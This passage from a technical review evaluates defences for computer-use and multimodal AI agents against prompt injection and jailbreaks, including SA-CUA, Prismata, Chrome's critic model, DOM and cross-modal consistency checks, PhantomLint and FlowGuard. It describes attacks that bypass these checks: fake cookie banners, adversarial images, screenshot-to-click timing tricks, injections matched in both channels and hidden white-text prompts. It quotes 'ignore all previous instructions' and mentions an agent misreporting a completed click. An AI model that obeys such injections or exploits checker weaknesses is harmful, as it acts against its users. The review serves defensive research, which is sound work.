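Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-NOVA (which they call CaMeL-CUA), the planner that never sees the screen. They adapted 65 tasks from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that plants injections in a forum, a file-sharing site and a chat service. Each injection presents a harmful action, such as deleting a file, as a necessary step in the user's task. They also wrote 78 tasks with value attacks, in which the injection substitutes a false value of the correct type, such as the address of someone impersonating a colleague. The planner was Qwen3.8-27B in every row except the last, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

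| | No defence | CaMeL-NOVA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted RedTeamCUA, attack success | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted RedTeamCUA, tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Value attacks, attack success | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Value attacks, tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld without attacks, tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM's website tasks without attacks, tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |
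| Planner tokens per completed task | 1× | 0.2× | 7.5× |

An attack counts as successful here if it worked in at least one of three runs. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA, which also completed far more tasks than CaMeL-NOVA. But the attacks were not adapted to SA-CUA. The value attacks were designed to get through typed questions, and no attack was built to exploit a weak unmasking rule or fool an endorsement source.

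SA-CUA also had two advantages on the RedTeamCUA tasks. Its classifier rejected the instructions for 14 of the 65 tasks as too vague, so the researchers gave SA-CUA clearer versions, while the other agents worked from the originals. The researchers had also developed the endorsement methods on these attack tasks. The results on OSWorld and the UCM websites are probably a better guide to how SA-CUA would do on ordinary work. There it completed only a little over half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. It did especially badly in the e-mail program Thunderbird, where it completed 8% of the value-attack tasks.

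CaMeL-NOVA completed about three of 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with about 21 for the unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues had reported better results, with their system completing, in one attempt, 28.4% of the tasks that Claude had solved. A weak planner may not explain the lower score, since GPT-5.6-Luna also scored 8.3%. In one of the new runs, the plan was sensible, but its installation command went into the desktop's search box instead of a terminal. More tailored planning advice might have raised the score, as in Foerster and colleagues' own tests.

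Another experiment suggests that most of SA-CUA's protection comes from the mask. Seip and colleagues removed endorsement and the restrictions on clicking, and let the planner read typed answers directly, which makes the system resemble UCM. One of 65 attacks then succeeded on the RedTeamCUA tasks, as did three of 78 value attacks. So typed answers can be exploited, but these attackers rarely managed it.

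Without endorsement, task completion rose from 80.0% to 98.5% on the RedTeamCUA tasks but fell from 92.9% to 69.0% on a set adapted from WASP. SA-CUA also uses endorsement to uncover particular controls, such as a comment box. When endorsement was removed, the agent had to find these controls through the quarantined model.

SA-CUA would cost less in practice than its token count suggests, because providers discount repeated text. About 73% of its planner tokens are a fixed block of instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives at every step. With the discounts, the factor falls from 7.5 to 4.2. This is still well above UCM's 1.05 to 1.84, although the tasks and models were different.

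### Can software label a page without the owner's help?

Most sites don't label their content for agents, so a version of UCM that works on today's web has to infer the labels. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the DOM with its text removed and asked for CSS selectors that cover the untrusted parts. They report that the selectors closely matched human labels. Seip and colleagues ran the same method with other models and found that it left 36.7% to 44.1% of untrusted free text visible.

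| | Nikolić and colleagues | Seip and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab | 115 screens from 18 web domains |
| Labelling model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna; Qwen3.8-27B |
| Unit counted | Each kind of element, by tag and class | Each visible item |
| Untrusted content left visible | 7%; 0%; 10% | 36.7%; 44.1% (free text only) |

The percentages for Nikolić and colleagues are recalculated as the share of untrusted elements missed. Their published rates are slightly lower because they count missed elements as a share of everything that either the person or the model marked.

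The gap may come partly from different definitions. Nikolić and colleagues call content untrusted in their threat model if the page's owner can't vouch for it. Their prompt to the labelling model uses a narrower definition, which covers only text or media that a third party wrote or uploaded and that could contain an injection, and excludes the platform's own scores and counts. Seip and colleagues count as untrusted anything that someone other than the site's operator can cause to change, including the number of open issues and the time of a post.

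The difference in definitions explains most of the results for short values such as dates, prices and counts, where UCM left about 94% visible. These values matter little for safety because they can't hold an instruction, and SA-CUA deliberately uncovers many of them. Seip and colleagues therefore report free text separately. The definitions mostly agree there, and both cover reviews, comments, titles and usernames.

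Some disagreement remains even there. Seip and colleagues treat an item as free text unless it fits one of 24 fixed patterns. A commit hash, the string of letters and digits that identifies a change to software, probably fits none of them, yet an attacker can't write a message in it, and UCM's prompt would leave it visible. The published figures don't show how many of the missed items are like this. About four fifths of them would have to be harmless to bring the 36.7% down to the 10% that Nikolić and colleagues found on GitLab. That seems like a lot, so the definitions probably account for only part of the gap.

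How each team counts misses may explain more of the difference. If the model misses the username beside every comment, Nikolić and colleagues count one missed type of element, while Seip and colleagues count every username on the page. The choice of model and sites may also matter.

Both sets of results are evidence against relying on inferred labels for a guarantee. UCM missed untrusted elements on two of the three sites even on its own test, and some WASP attacks needed only one visible element to succeed.

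SA-CUA masked all 6,467 pieces of untrusted free text in the full test, which also included desktop programs. These came from only 160 screens, some of them near duplicates, so the result is compatible with leaks on up to about 2% of similar screens. On web pages, SA-CUA also masked 56% of trusted items with GPT-5.6-Luna's rules and 77% with Qwen's, compared with about 5% for UCM. This helps explain the low completion rates, since some tasks failed because the agent couldn't find a masked button for sorting flights or cancelling an appointment.

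### Prismata and the path to a button

*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) uses the page's structure to limit both what an agent can read and what it can click. It needs no labels from the site. It protects agents that receive the page as text from the accessibility tree and does not cover images.

To decide whether the agent may use the shop's order button, Prismata follows the path to it from the top of the DOM, perhaps through the product panel and the purchase box. A model receives this path, the button's text and the user's request, and judges whether the task requires the button. A review elsewhere on the page can't affect this judgment because the model doesn't see it. The model should judge a link to the account settings unnecessary, in which case Prismata disables it.

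This doesn't work for a "Reply" button inside a review, because the path to the button may contain the reviewer's words. Prismata therefore also shows a model each path one level at a time, starting from the top. If a heading or a class name such as `customer-reviews` indicates that other people's content comes next, Prismata labels everything below it as untrusted and the model reads no further.

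Another model, which sees only the user's request, decides what kinds of content the task needs. Reordering coffee filters doesn't require reviews, so Prismata removes them. If the user had asked for the best-reviewed filters, the agent would see the reviews but couldn't click on anything in them.

In that second case the agent reads the attacker's text, which UCM and SA-CUA would prevent. An injection might still take control of the agent, but Prismata's software would block clicks that the task doesn't need. If the task includes a purchase, the software wouldn't stop the agent from buying from the wrong seller. Villa and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases and give the example of fake reviews that influence the choice of product.

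Villa and colleagues also measured how often a path gives no warning. Language models marked 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 pages. Of those pieces, 1,086 contained something clickable, and 94 of these had no heading or name to signal the boundary first. The paper reports this as 0.10% of all untrusted content, but most of that content contains nothing to click. The 94 make up 8.7% of the pieces where a warning matters, or about one for every 60 pages. Most of them were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were buttons and other controls.

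In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without attacks, completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. In an adaptive test on 20 tasks, no attack succeeded. These are strong results for pop-ups, but Prismata can usually remove a pop-up because few tasks need one. A harder test would put the injection in a review that the agent has to read.

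### What Chrome does

Google's published design for its Chrome agent relies less on hiding content. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), of the Chrome security team, explains that the planner is a Gemini model that reads the page, including untrusted text, which makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. Google trains the model on known attacks and tells it to prioritise the user's instructions. A separate classifier checks every page for injections while the agent works.

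The main structural defence is a second model, the User Alignment Critic. It receives a description of each action the planner proposes, without the unfiltered page content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. This reverses the dual-LLM pattern, because the model exposed to the page makes the plan and the isolated model checks it. The critic should stop the agent from adding a gift card to the basket, but it may well approve a click on "Buy" for the wrong seller's coffee filters, since the user did ask for filters. To catch that error, it would need a description that names the seller, and the name would ultimately come from the page.

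Chrome's design also limits the agent by origin, which is roughly the site a piece of content comes from. Advertisements often appear in an iframe, a page from another origin embedded in the main page. In the full design, the planner doesn't see iframes from origins unrelated to the task. The version Parker describes as already built tracks only the origins where the agent may both read and act. Neither version would hide the review with the card, because the shop serves it as part of its own page.

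For purchases, payments and messages, the agent is designed to stop and ask the user to approve the step or complete it. In the coffee filter example, this may be the only layer that catches the wrong seller, and it works only if the user notices the name. Parker gives no attack success rates for any layer. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

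## Does comparing a page's image with its code catch attacks?

The designs in the previous section use a page's structure to decide what the planner may see. Software can also compare that structure with the image of the screen, which is the most direct form of cross-modal validation. This would suit CaMeL-NOVA, whose planner never sees the screen but whose quarantined model can still be fooled into clicking the wrong thing (branch steering). If that model returns a position for the order button, the software would check that the page's code has an order button there.

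*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a link's destination is in the page's HTML but not in the screenshot. A defence that uses only screenshots therefore can't tell where a harmless-looking link leads.

### Two checks on a click

Foerster and colleagues added two such checks to CaMeL-NOVA. They took the idea from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers write several independent programs for the same job and treat any disagreement between the outputs as a sign of a fault. The simpler check, DOM Consistency, works like this when the plan looks for something to click:

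1. A line of the plan asks for an element, such as a button that accepts cookies.
2. The quarantined model, UI-TARS in these tests, looks at the screenshot and returns a pair of coordinates.
3. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the plan's request, the coordinates and the DOM. It looks for a mismatch, such as a click that would land in an advertisement or on a transparent layer above the page.
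4. If it reports an attack, the interpreter aborts the run. Otherwise, the click goes ahead.

Multi-Modal Consensus keeps this check and adds GPT-5, which receives the screenshot, the plan's request and the quarantined model's answer. Each of the three models comes from a different company. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work in which images computed to fool one model rarely fooled another, so a checker from another company might detect an attack that UI-TARS missed.

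Both checkers are ordinary language models that read untrusted content, so an attacker could target them with injections as well as the agent. Foerster and colleagues raise this objection against AgentSentinel, another group's system that uses a language model to audit the agent's actions. They describe their own checks as a best effort with no formal guarantee.

### Who wrote the code?

The main test was the fake cookie notice described earlier, which sits inside an advertising banner and sends the agent to the attacker's site. Whether the DOM check can recognise it depends on the type of banner.

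In a static Google banner, the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link, and Google's template supplies the code around them, including the word "Advertisement". The screenshot shows a cookie notice where the code shows an advertisement, so there is a mismatch for the checker to find.

In an HTML5 banner, the advertiser also supplies code. The checker receives a version of the DOM that lists only the page's innermost elements, which here the attacker wrote. The code shows a cookie notice exactly where the screenshot does, and the "Advertisement" label is gone. A checker that also received the surrounding frames and the site each came from might catch this version of the attack, though a site can serve third-party content as part of its own page.

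The DOM determines what the browser will do with a click, so Foerster and colleagues are partly right to call it the "ground-truth". But a stranger's words are no more reliable in the DOM than in the image. In the coffee filter example, the other seller wrote the listing's title and supplied its photo. If the quarantined model picks this listing, the checker will find coffee filters in both the image and the code.

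The timing of the comparison also matters. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that takes place between an agent's screenshot and its click. The page's code changed in that interval so that an order went to the attacker's server, and the agent reported that it had clicked "Place Order". The screenshots from before and after the change were identical in every pixel, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. Comparing the screenshot with the code would help only if the checker read the code after the change.

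A language model may take several seconds to check a click, which gives the page more time to change. Ordinary software could look up the element under the coordinates again just before clicking. This attacker could already run code in the user's session, for example through a browser extension, which is far more access than a reviewer or an advertiser normally has.

### Ten attacks and seventeen tasks

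Foerster and colleagues measured false alarms on the same 17 OSWorld tasks they used to compare planners, and measured detection on ten runs of the cookie attack. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| | DOM Consistency | Multi-Modal Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 4 of 17 (24%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 7% to 50% | 4% to 43% |
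| Attacks counted as detected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 26% to 88% | 19% to 81% |
| Tokens, relative to an agent without isolation | 5.0× | 6.6× |
| Cost of outside models for the 17 tasks | $11.57 | $18.37 |

The intervals are too wide to show which check is better, or even that either catches more than a third of attacks. The detection figures also aren't comparable, because DOM Consistency was tested on the static Google banner and Multi-Modal Consensus was apparently tested on the harder version with its own code. Consensus may be the better check despite its lower score. Foerster and colleagues judge the screenshot checker better at distinguishing real cookie notices from fake ones, probably because a screenshot carries more information than the accessibility tree.

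It is also unclear what they counted as a true positive. They describe the measure as how often the check flagged the attack, but their explanation of the result discusses runs in which the attack failed for a different reason. Some plans looked for the cookie notice only among "button" elements. A static banner is a picture and contains no buttons, so the search returned nothing and there was no click for the checker to judge.

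Two very different results could lie behind the 60%:

- The checker may have flagged the attack in six runs, while in the other four the agent never tried to click on the fake. This fits the claim that the DOM check flags any click inside a static banner. It would mean that the check caught every attack it had a chance to catch.
- The six may simply be the runs in which the attack failed, for whatever reason. This fits the remark that the attack always succeeds when the plan searches for cookie notices in the usual way. The check might then have contributed nothing.

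Foerster and colleagues conclude from the failed attacks that a plan should ask for specific types of element rather than search the whole screen. This would require no extra model calls and would help against static banners, but an advertiser who can write code could get around it by adding a button.

The false-alarm totals of 4 and 3 out of 17 tasks appear to cover up to five attempts at each task, so the rate for a single run would be lower. Foerster and colleagues give the number of tasks falsely flagged after each attempt for the eight Chrome tasks. For DOM Consistency, the count was zero after one attempt, two after the second and three from the third onward. For Consensus, it was two after the first attempt and rose to three on the fifth.

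However, the checkers' prompt covered only injections in advertising banners on common websites. A checker with these instructions is unlikely to flag a card in a customer's review photo. Foerster and colleagues report that any attempt to cover more kinds of attack greatly reduced utility.

False alarms also build up over a task, because CaMeL-NOVA can check every answer about the screen, not just the final click. If each run involved 20 checks, each with an independent 1.3% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm.

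### An image that passed both checks

The altered banner from the earlier section, which made UI-TARS click a drug's link instead of the link to the natural products database, also passed both checks. It did so even when Foerster and colleagues made the checkers so sensitive that they raised very many false alarms on harmless pages.

The checkers were watching for banners, so a click on the banner would have looked wrong. The altered pixels instead shifted the click to a genuine link elsewhere on the page, which the screenshot and the code both showed correctly. UI-TARS also output a plausible reason for its choice, so the checkers saw accurate page content and a slightly odd answer to a vague request.

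This attack can work even when a second model from another vendor checks the answer. The researchers computed the image for UI-TARS alone. It didn't have to distort what GPT-5 saw, because GPT-5 only had to accept a wrong answer as reasonable. A stricter question might have helped, such as whether the page had a better match for the plan's request. But a checker that can answer this reliably is already doing the quarantined model's job, so the developer might as well use it in that model's place.

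A demonstration on one page shows that such an image exists, but not how often an attacker could produce one. Later work has tried to make these attacks less fragile. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes images designed to keep misleading an agent when the surrounding content changes.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* covers ten defences for agents that operate a computer and eleven for agents that operate a browser. Attacks adapted to the defences still got through, and those that succeeded against one agent also worked on others without further changes. A fake cookie notice that looks genuine presumably works on several models for the same reason that it would fool several people.

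### How much do rare attacks and shared mistakes matter?

The two calculations that follow are illustrations. They use the measured rates as if they were exact, which the small samples don't justify.

Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an attack. Let $r$ be that share, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the rate of false alarms. With the DOM check's figures, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.6}{0.001 \times 0.6 + 0.999 \times 0.235} \approx 0.25\%.$$

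In 100,000 tasks, there would be 100 attacks. The check would catch 60 of them, miss 40 and raise about 23,500 false alarms. A user who gets nearly 400 false alarms for each real one will soon approve everything without looking, so asking the user what to do about an alarm would help little. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

A better detection rate would barely change this. Even if the check caught every attack, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

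The other calculation concerns what a developer gains by running two checks. Suppose one misses 40% of attacks and the other misses 50%, and that either can stop the agent. (These are the miss rates from the table, treated as if they belonged to separate checks that had faced the same attacks.) If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of attacks. If they have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

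$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates. With $\rho = 0.5$, this comes to about 32%. The worst case is 40%, where the weaker check catches nothing that the better one misses.

Two models may well make the same mistakes, since they were trained on similar data and are looking at the same deceptive page. The attacker also affects how often their mistakes coincide. Treating the 20% miss rate as independent assumes that attacks are chosen without regard to the checks, but an attacker who knows about both checks will look for an attack that falls in the missed 20% and use it repeatedly. The drug link is an attack of this kind.

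The second check also adds false alarms. If the two checks' false alarms were independent, the rates in the table would combine to stop 37% of harmless tasks. The measured rate for consensus was lower than for the DOM check alone, even though consensus includes the DOM check. The difference is a single task, so it could be chance, or the screenshot checker may sometimes have overridden the DOM check.

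Multi-Modal Consensus also more than tripled the cost of CaMeL-NOVA's outside models, which was $5.40 without it. Foerster and colleagues attribute the increase to the long prompt a checker needs to tell real notices from fake ones, and to the expensive models used for checking. Cheaper models would lower the cost but would probably make more mistakes.

### The same instruction in both channels

An attacker can also evade the comparison by putting the same content in both the image and the code. On a phone this takes no effort, because a stranger's message normally appears both on the screen and in the accessibility tree.

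Wang and colleagues study this situation in *MobileInject*, the phone benchmark from the first section. Its 108 cases combine nine everyday tasks, such as writing a note or adding a contact, with twelve attacker goals, and the agent can take up to 20 actions in each case. Across nine models, attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average in one agent framework and 50% in the other. Agents completed the users' tasks only 18% and 11% of the time, respectively.

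The researchers ran a controlled comparison on four of the tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older Google model, to separate the effect of using both channels from the effect of repetition.

| Where the injected instruction appeared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Once in the structured text | 68.8% |
| Twice in the structured text | 72.9% |
| Twice in the screenshot | 27.8% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

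In the last condition, the agent completed none of the users' tasks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the channels reinforce each other. From the agents' recorded reasoning, they infer that the screenshot ties the instruction to what is currently on the screen, while the structured text makes it easy to act on. The data only weakly support this. If each of the four tasks was run with all twelve goals, the gap between 72.9% and 85.4% is six cases out of 48, which could be chance. The screenshot figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 48, so it must be based on a different total. The 30 cases mentioned in the first section, in which only the matching pair succeeded, also support the conclusion, but they compare two exposures, one in each channel, with a single exposure.

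The problem for a consistency check doesn't depend on reinforcement. Let $V$ be the text visible in the rendered image and $X$ the text in the code. A comparison can flag text that is in the code but not visible ($X \setminus V$) or visible but not in the code ($V \setminus X$). An instruction in $V \cap X$ is in neither set. Wang and colleagues define their matched attack as one that puts the same instruction in both channels, so it passes any check for agreement, whatever the instruction says.

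The coffee filter example can involve all three situations.

| Where the attacker's words are | Example | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the code | Review text in the colour of the background | A difference, and often a suspicious one |
| Only in the image | The card in the review photo | A difference, but so is the lettering on every packet in every photo |
| In both | An ordinary typed review | No difference |

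The words on the card in the photo are visible in the page's image but missing from the DOM, which contains only a reference to the picture. Shop pages are full of pictures with words in them, though, so a check that flagged every such mismatch would stop the agent on nearly every page. Flagging only the suspicious ones would rely on judging the wording, as the filters discussed earlier do.

In the phone tests, a simple check for agreement between the two channels would have flagged injections that appeared in only one channel and passed those that appeared in both. It would therefore have blocked the less effective attacks and missed the most effective one, which is also the realistic one because it needs only an ordinary message.

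Wang and colleagues nevertheless list "cross-modal consistency checking" among the defences that phone agents need, though they didn't test it. They instead tested five ways of prompting the model to be careful, using GLM-4.5V, one of the most easily hijacked models in the study. The best of these reduced attack success from 83% to 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two of their other suggestions look more promising against matched content: filtering what the agent observes by its source, which is a form of trust isolation, and checking each action against the phone's actual state, which doesn't depend on the two channels disagreeing.

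### Hidden text in documents

Comparison works much better when the attacker has a reason to hide something from human readers. Some job applicants put instructions for an AI screener in their CVs in white text, and some researchers do the same in papers to get a favourable automated review. A person reading the page sees nothing unusual, but software that extracts the text from the file passes the instructions to the model. Hiding instructions this way requires the rendered page to differ from the text layer, which is the difference that comparison checks for.

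Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a detector on this difference. It handles PDF files and web pages in four steps:

1. It divides the document's stored text into blocks.
2. A small language model compares each block with a list of ten typical phrases, such as "recommend accepting this paper", and picks out passages with a similar meaning.
3. For each block with such a passage, the software renders the part of the page that the block occupies and runs OCR on the resulting image.
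4. Words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result count as hidden. The software raises an alarm if the hidden words overlap with the suspicious passage.

In the notation above, the alarm covers $S \cap (X \setminus V)$, where $S$ is the suspicious text. Text must be both suspicious and hidden to trigger the alarm, because a paper about prompt injection may be full of visible suspicious phrases, and a harmless file may contain hidden text for technical reasons. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the words, because OCR misses white letters, tiny type, text behind a picture and text beyond the edge of the page.

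OCR can be too sensitive for this comparison. The program Murray used could read letters that no human reader would notice because their shade was almost identical to the white background. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

Murray ran three tests:

| Test | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents covering nine ways of hiding text | 26 | Found the hidden prompt in all of them |
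| Papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 alarms, all false (0.09%) |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Found the prompt in all of them |

Another six real documents contained a plainly visible prompt, and PhantomLint flagged none of them. Murray intended this, because the tool is designed to detect hidden prompts, but it also means that an attacker who leaves the instruction visible gets past it.

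At a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, about half of PhantomLint's alarms would be real even if only one document in 1,000 had a hidden prompt, assuming it caught them all. In the earlier illustration, only 0.25% of alarms were real. Checking a conference paper took 68 seconds on a 2021 laptop, which a conference could tolerate more easily than an agent that has to check every page it opens.

The perfect detection score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases known from hidden prompts, including "ignore all previous instructions" and "well qualified candidate", and PhantomLint's own list contains the same or very similar phrases. The test shows that the comparison with OCR works on real files, but it provides little evidence about prompts in unfamiliar wording, which might never reach the OCR step. The evaluation included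 no adaptive attack.

Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Their authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

PhantomLint compares two lists of words using software that cannot follow instructions, whereas DOM Consistency asks a language model whether a click seems right. PhantomLint's comparison is narrower, but its alarms are much harder to suppress with injected instructions.

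The method would also work for an agent that reads a page's code. It could catch the one-pixel text that scans of the open web have found, provided the wording resembled something on the list. It wouldn't help an agent that works only from screenshots, because that agent never receives text that the page doesn't display.

How much an attacker needs to hide an instruction also depends on who else reads the page. A conference reviewer who noticed an instruction to praise a paper would probably reject the paper, and an employer would treat a CV the same way. On the shop's page, the user has sent an agent to avoid reading the reviews, so whoever posted the card can leave it visible.

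## Can disagreement between image and text reveal an attack?

A photo attached to a message has no underlying page code, so a detector can only compare it with the accompanying text. Because the two rarely contain the same words, the detector must compare their meanings. The detectors in this section do this using either a model's embeddings or the probabilities the model assigns to its next word.

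They share a general form. For an input $x$, which consists of an image and a text, the software computes a score $a(x)$ that should be higher when the two fit together abnormally. It flags the input if

$$a(x) > \tau.$$

The developer sets the threshold $\tau$ by running the detector on harmless inputs, for example so that 95% of them pass. This requires no examples of attacks, which is useful because new attacks keep appearing. Raising $\tau$ lets more attacks through, and lowering it blocks more harmless inputs.

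Because the score belongs to the pair, it could catch harmful combinations that separate filters have to let through.

### Denoising the image or redrawing it

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built an early detector called CIDER for jailbreaks in which the user asks a harmful question and attaches an image with pixel changes computed to make the model answer. They found that such an image is closer to the question in the model's embeddings than an ordinary photo is, but that this similarity varied too much between questions to be a good score by itself. CIDER therefore measures how much the similarity drops after the image is run through a denoiser, a network that removes fine-grained noise. Denoising removes part of the attacker's pattern, which an ordinary photo doesn't contain, so CIDER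 flags the pair if the drop exceeds a set threshold.

CIDER detected about 80% of 800 attacks and added about a second per input. The success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 60% to zero. But the protected models also scored about 30% lower on ordinary visual tasks, although the threshold was meant to pass 95% of clean images. Xu and colleagues blame this on refusing outright whenever CIDER flags an image. The data they used to set the threshold probably contributed too, because it paired clean photos with unrelated harmful questions. An ordinary question is about its photo, so the two start out similar, and denoising can reduce that similarity even without an attack.

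*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks without using the user's text. The model captions the image, a generator draws a new picture from the caption, and image encoders compare the new picture with the original. If altered pixels make the model describe a dog as a bus, the new picture will show a bus. Detection accuracy ranged from 67% on the model MiniGPT-4 to 99% on BLIP-2, and checking each image took about 15 seconds. Against an adaptive attack with full access to the system, accuracy stayed above 98% when MirrorCheck combined at least seven encoders. However, that test used only ten pairs of images and target captions, and even a perfect result on so few attacks would be compatible with a true miss rate of about a quarter.

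CIDER and MirrorCheck both did badly in a later comparison, *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026). On VizWiz, a set of often blurred photos taken by blind people, the model's accuracy fell from 56% to 35% with CIDER and to 38% with MirrorCheck. Both detectors also let through about a quarter of the jailbreaks that combined image and text. These attacks were not adapted to either detector, so the comparison shows that newer methods perform better, not that attackers have broken the older ones.

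### Asking the model three times

The newer method is FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It runs the protected model three times before allowing it to answer:

1. The model receives only the text.
2. The model receives only the image, with the neutral request "Describe this image".
3. The model receives the image and the text together.

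FlowGuard doesn't wait for full answers. Each time, it records only the probability of every possible first token. This gives three distributions, $P_t$ for the text, $P_v$ for the image and $P_m$ for both, from which it calculates four numbers:

$$U_v = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, P_v),$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t \,\|\, P_v), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P_t) + H(P_v)\big) - H(P_m).$$

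$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution predicts another. $U_v$ is therefore large when the model, given both inputs, assigns high probability to first tokens that were unlikely from the text alone, so the image has changed its response. $U_t$ measures the influence of the text in the same way. The redundancy $R$ uses a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and is 1 when the text-only and image-only predictions are identical. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The synergy $S$ is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is, on average, with one.

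The names come from partial information decomposition, a theory that divides the information two sources give about a target into shared, unique and joint parts. The actual decomposition is intractable to compute for a large model, so FlowGuard uses the four numbers as stand-ins.

An isolation forest algorithm then decides whether the four numbers are unusual. It repeatedly splits the data at random and counts a point as an outlier if it ends up alone after few splits. Yeon and colleagues trained it on 10,000 everyday questions about photos from a dataset called VQAv2, though about 2,000 would have been enough. If an input is an outlier, FlowGuard blocks the answer.

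In one of their examples, the user asks "What can I cook with this?" and attaches a photo of household chemicals. The text alone suggests food, and the image alone suggests chemicals. Together they push the model towards responses that neither made likely on its own, and the model's uncertainty rises, so $S$ is negative.

### Nine jailbreaks

Yeon and colleagues tested nine jailbreak methods: three that use only text, three that use only the image and three that use both. The table gives each group's average on LLaVA-1.5-7B, calculated from their results on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with pictures. Llama Guard 4 is a Meta classifier that checks an input against a list of hazards but doesn't measure consistency.

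| Share of jailbreaks that succeeded | No defence | CIDER | MirrorCheck | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 49% | 49% | 7% | 12% |
| Image only | 64% | 13% | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| Both | 93% | 23% | 25% | 14% | 9% |

FlowGuard stopped about nine in ten of the image and combined attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and nearly four in five of the text attacks, where Llama Guard 4 did better. FlowGuard's advantage was clearest on VLSU, a benchmark chosen for harm that arises only when image and text are combined. There, Llama Guard 4 let through 24% of the combined attacks and FlowGuard 9%.

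The results were similar on two other small open models and on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. FlowGuard doesn't need a model's weights, but it does need its token probabilities, and some commercial interfaces return only the highest ones. When FlowGuard used the top 20 token probabilities from GPT-4.1-mini, the average attack success rate was 10.4%. Yeon and colleagues don't report the attack success rate without the defence or the false-alarm rate for that model, so it is hard to judge this result.

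FlowGuard took 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 8.5 for CIDER and 4.5 for MirrorCheck on the same hardware, which is the basis for its claimed speed-up of up to six times. But Xu and colleagues had measured about one second for CIDER, so the advantage over CIDER depends heavily on who implements it.

### Where to set the threshold

The reported false-alarm rate is 2.4% across VQAv2, VizWiz and MOSSBench (a set of harmless requests that sound sensitive), and the model's average accuracy on these sets fell by 2.4 percentage points. These figures are somewhat inconsistent. The unprotected model answered about 73% of the questions correctly, so if false alarms were random, about a quarter of them would have blocked answers that were wrong anyway. A 2.4-point drop would then require a false-alarm rate of about 3.3%.

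Yeon and colleagues also varied the threshold by setting the share of the training data that the detector treats as abnormal.

| Share treated as abnormal | False alarms | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Automatic (the default) | 2.4% | 8.2% |

The usual trade-off between false alarms and attack success is surprisingly favourable in the first five rows. Moving from the fifth row to the first removes almost all the false alarms and raises attack success by only seven points. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the setting in the first row produces about one false alarm per attack, while the setting in the fifth produces about 98. Where attacks are rare, the first row looks much more usable than the default.

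The default setting in the last row beats the 5% setting on both measures, which is odd because changing the threshold on a single score can only trade one kind of error for the other. With 2.4% false alarms, its attack success rate should be between 9.5% and 11.4%. Yeon and colleagues present the result as an advantage of the automatic setting, but that setting also only moves the threshold. The rows may come from different data or differently trained detectors, or one of the figures may be wrong.

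### Is disagreement what gives the attack away?

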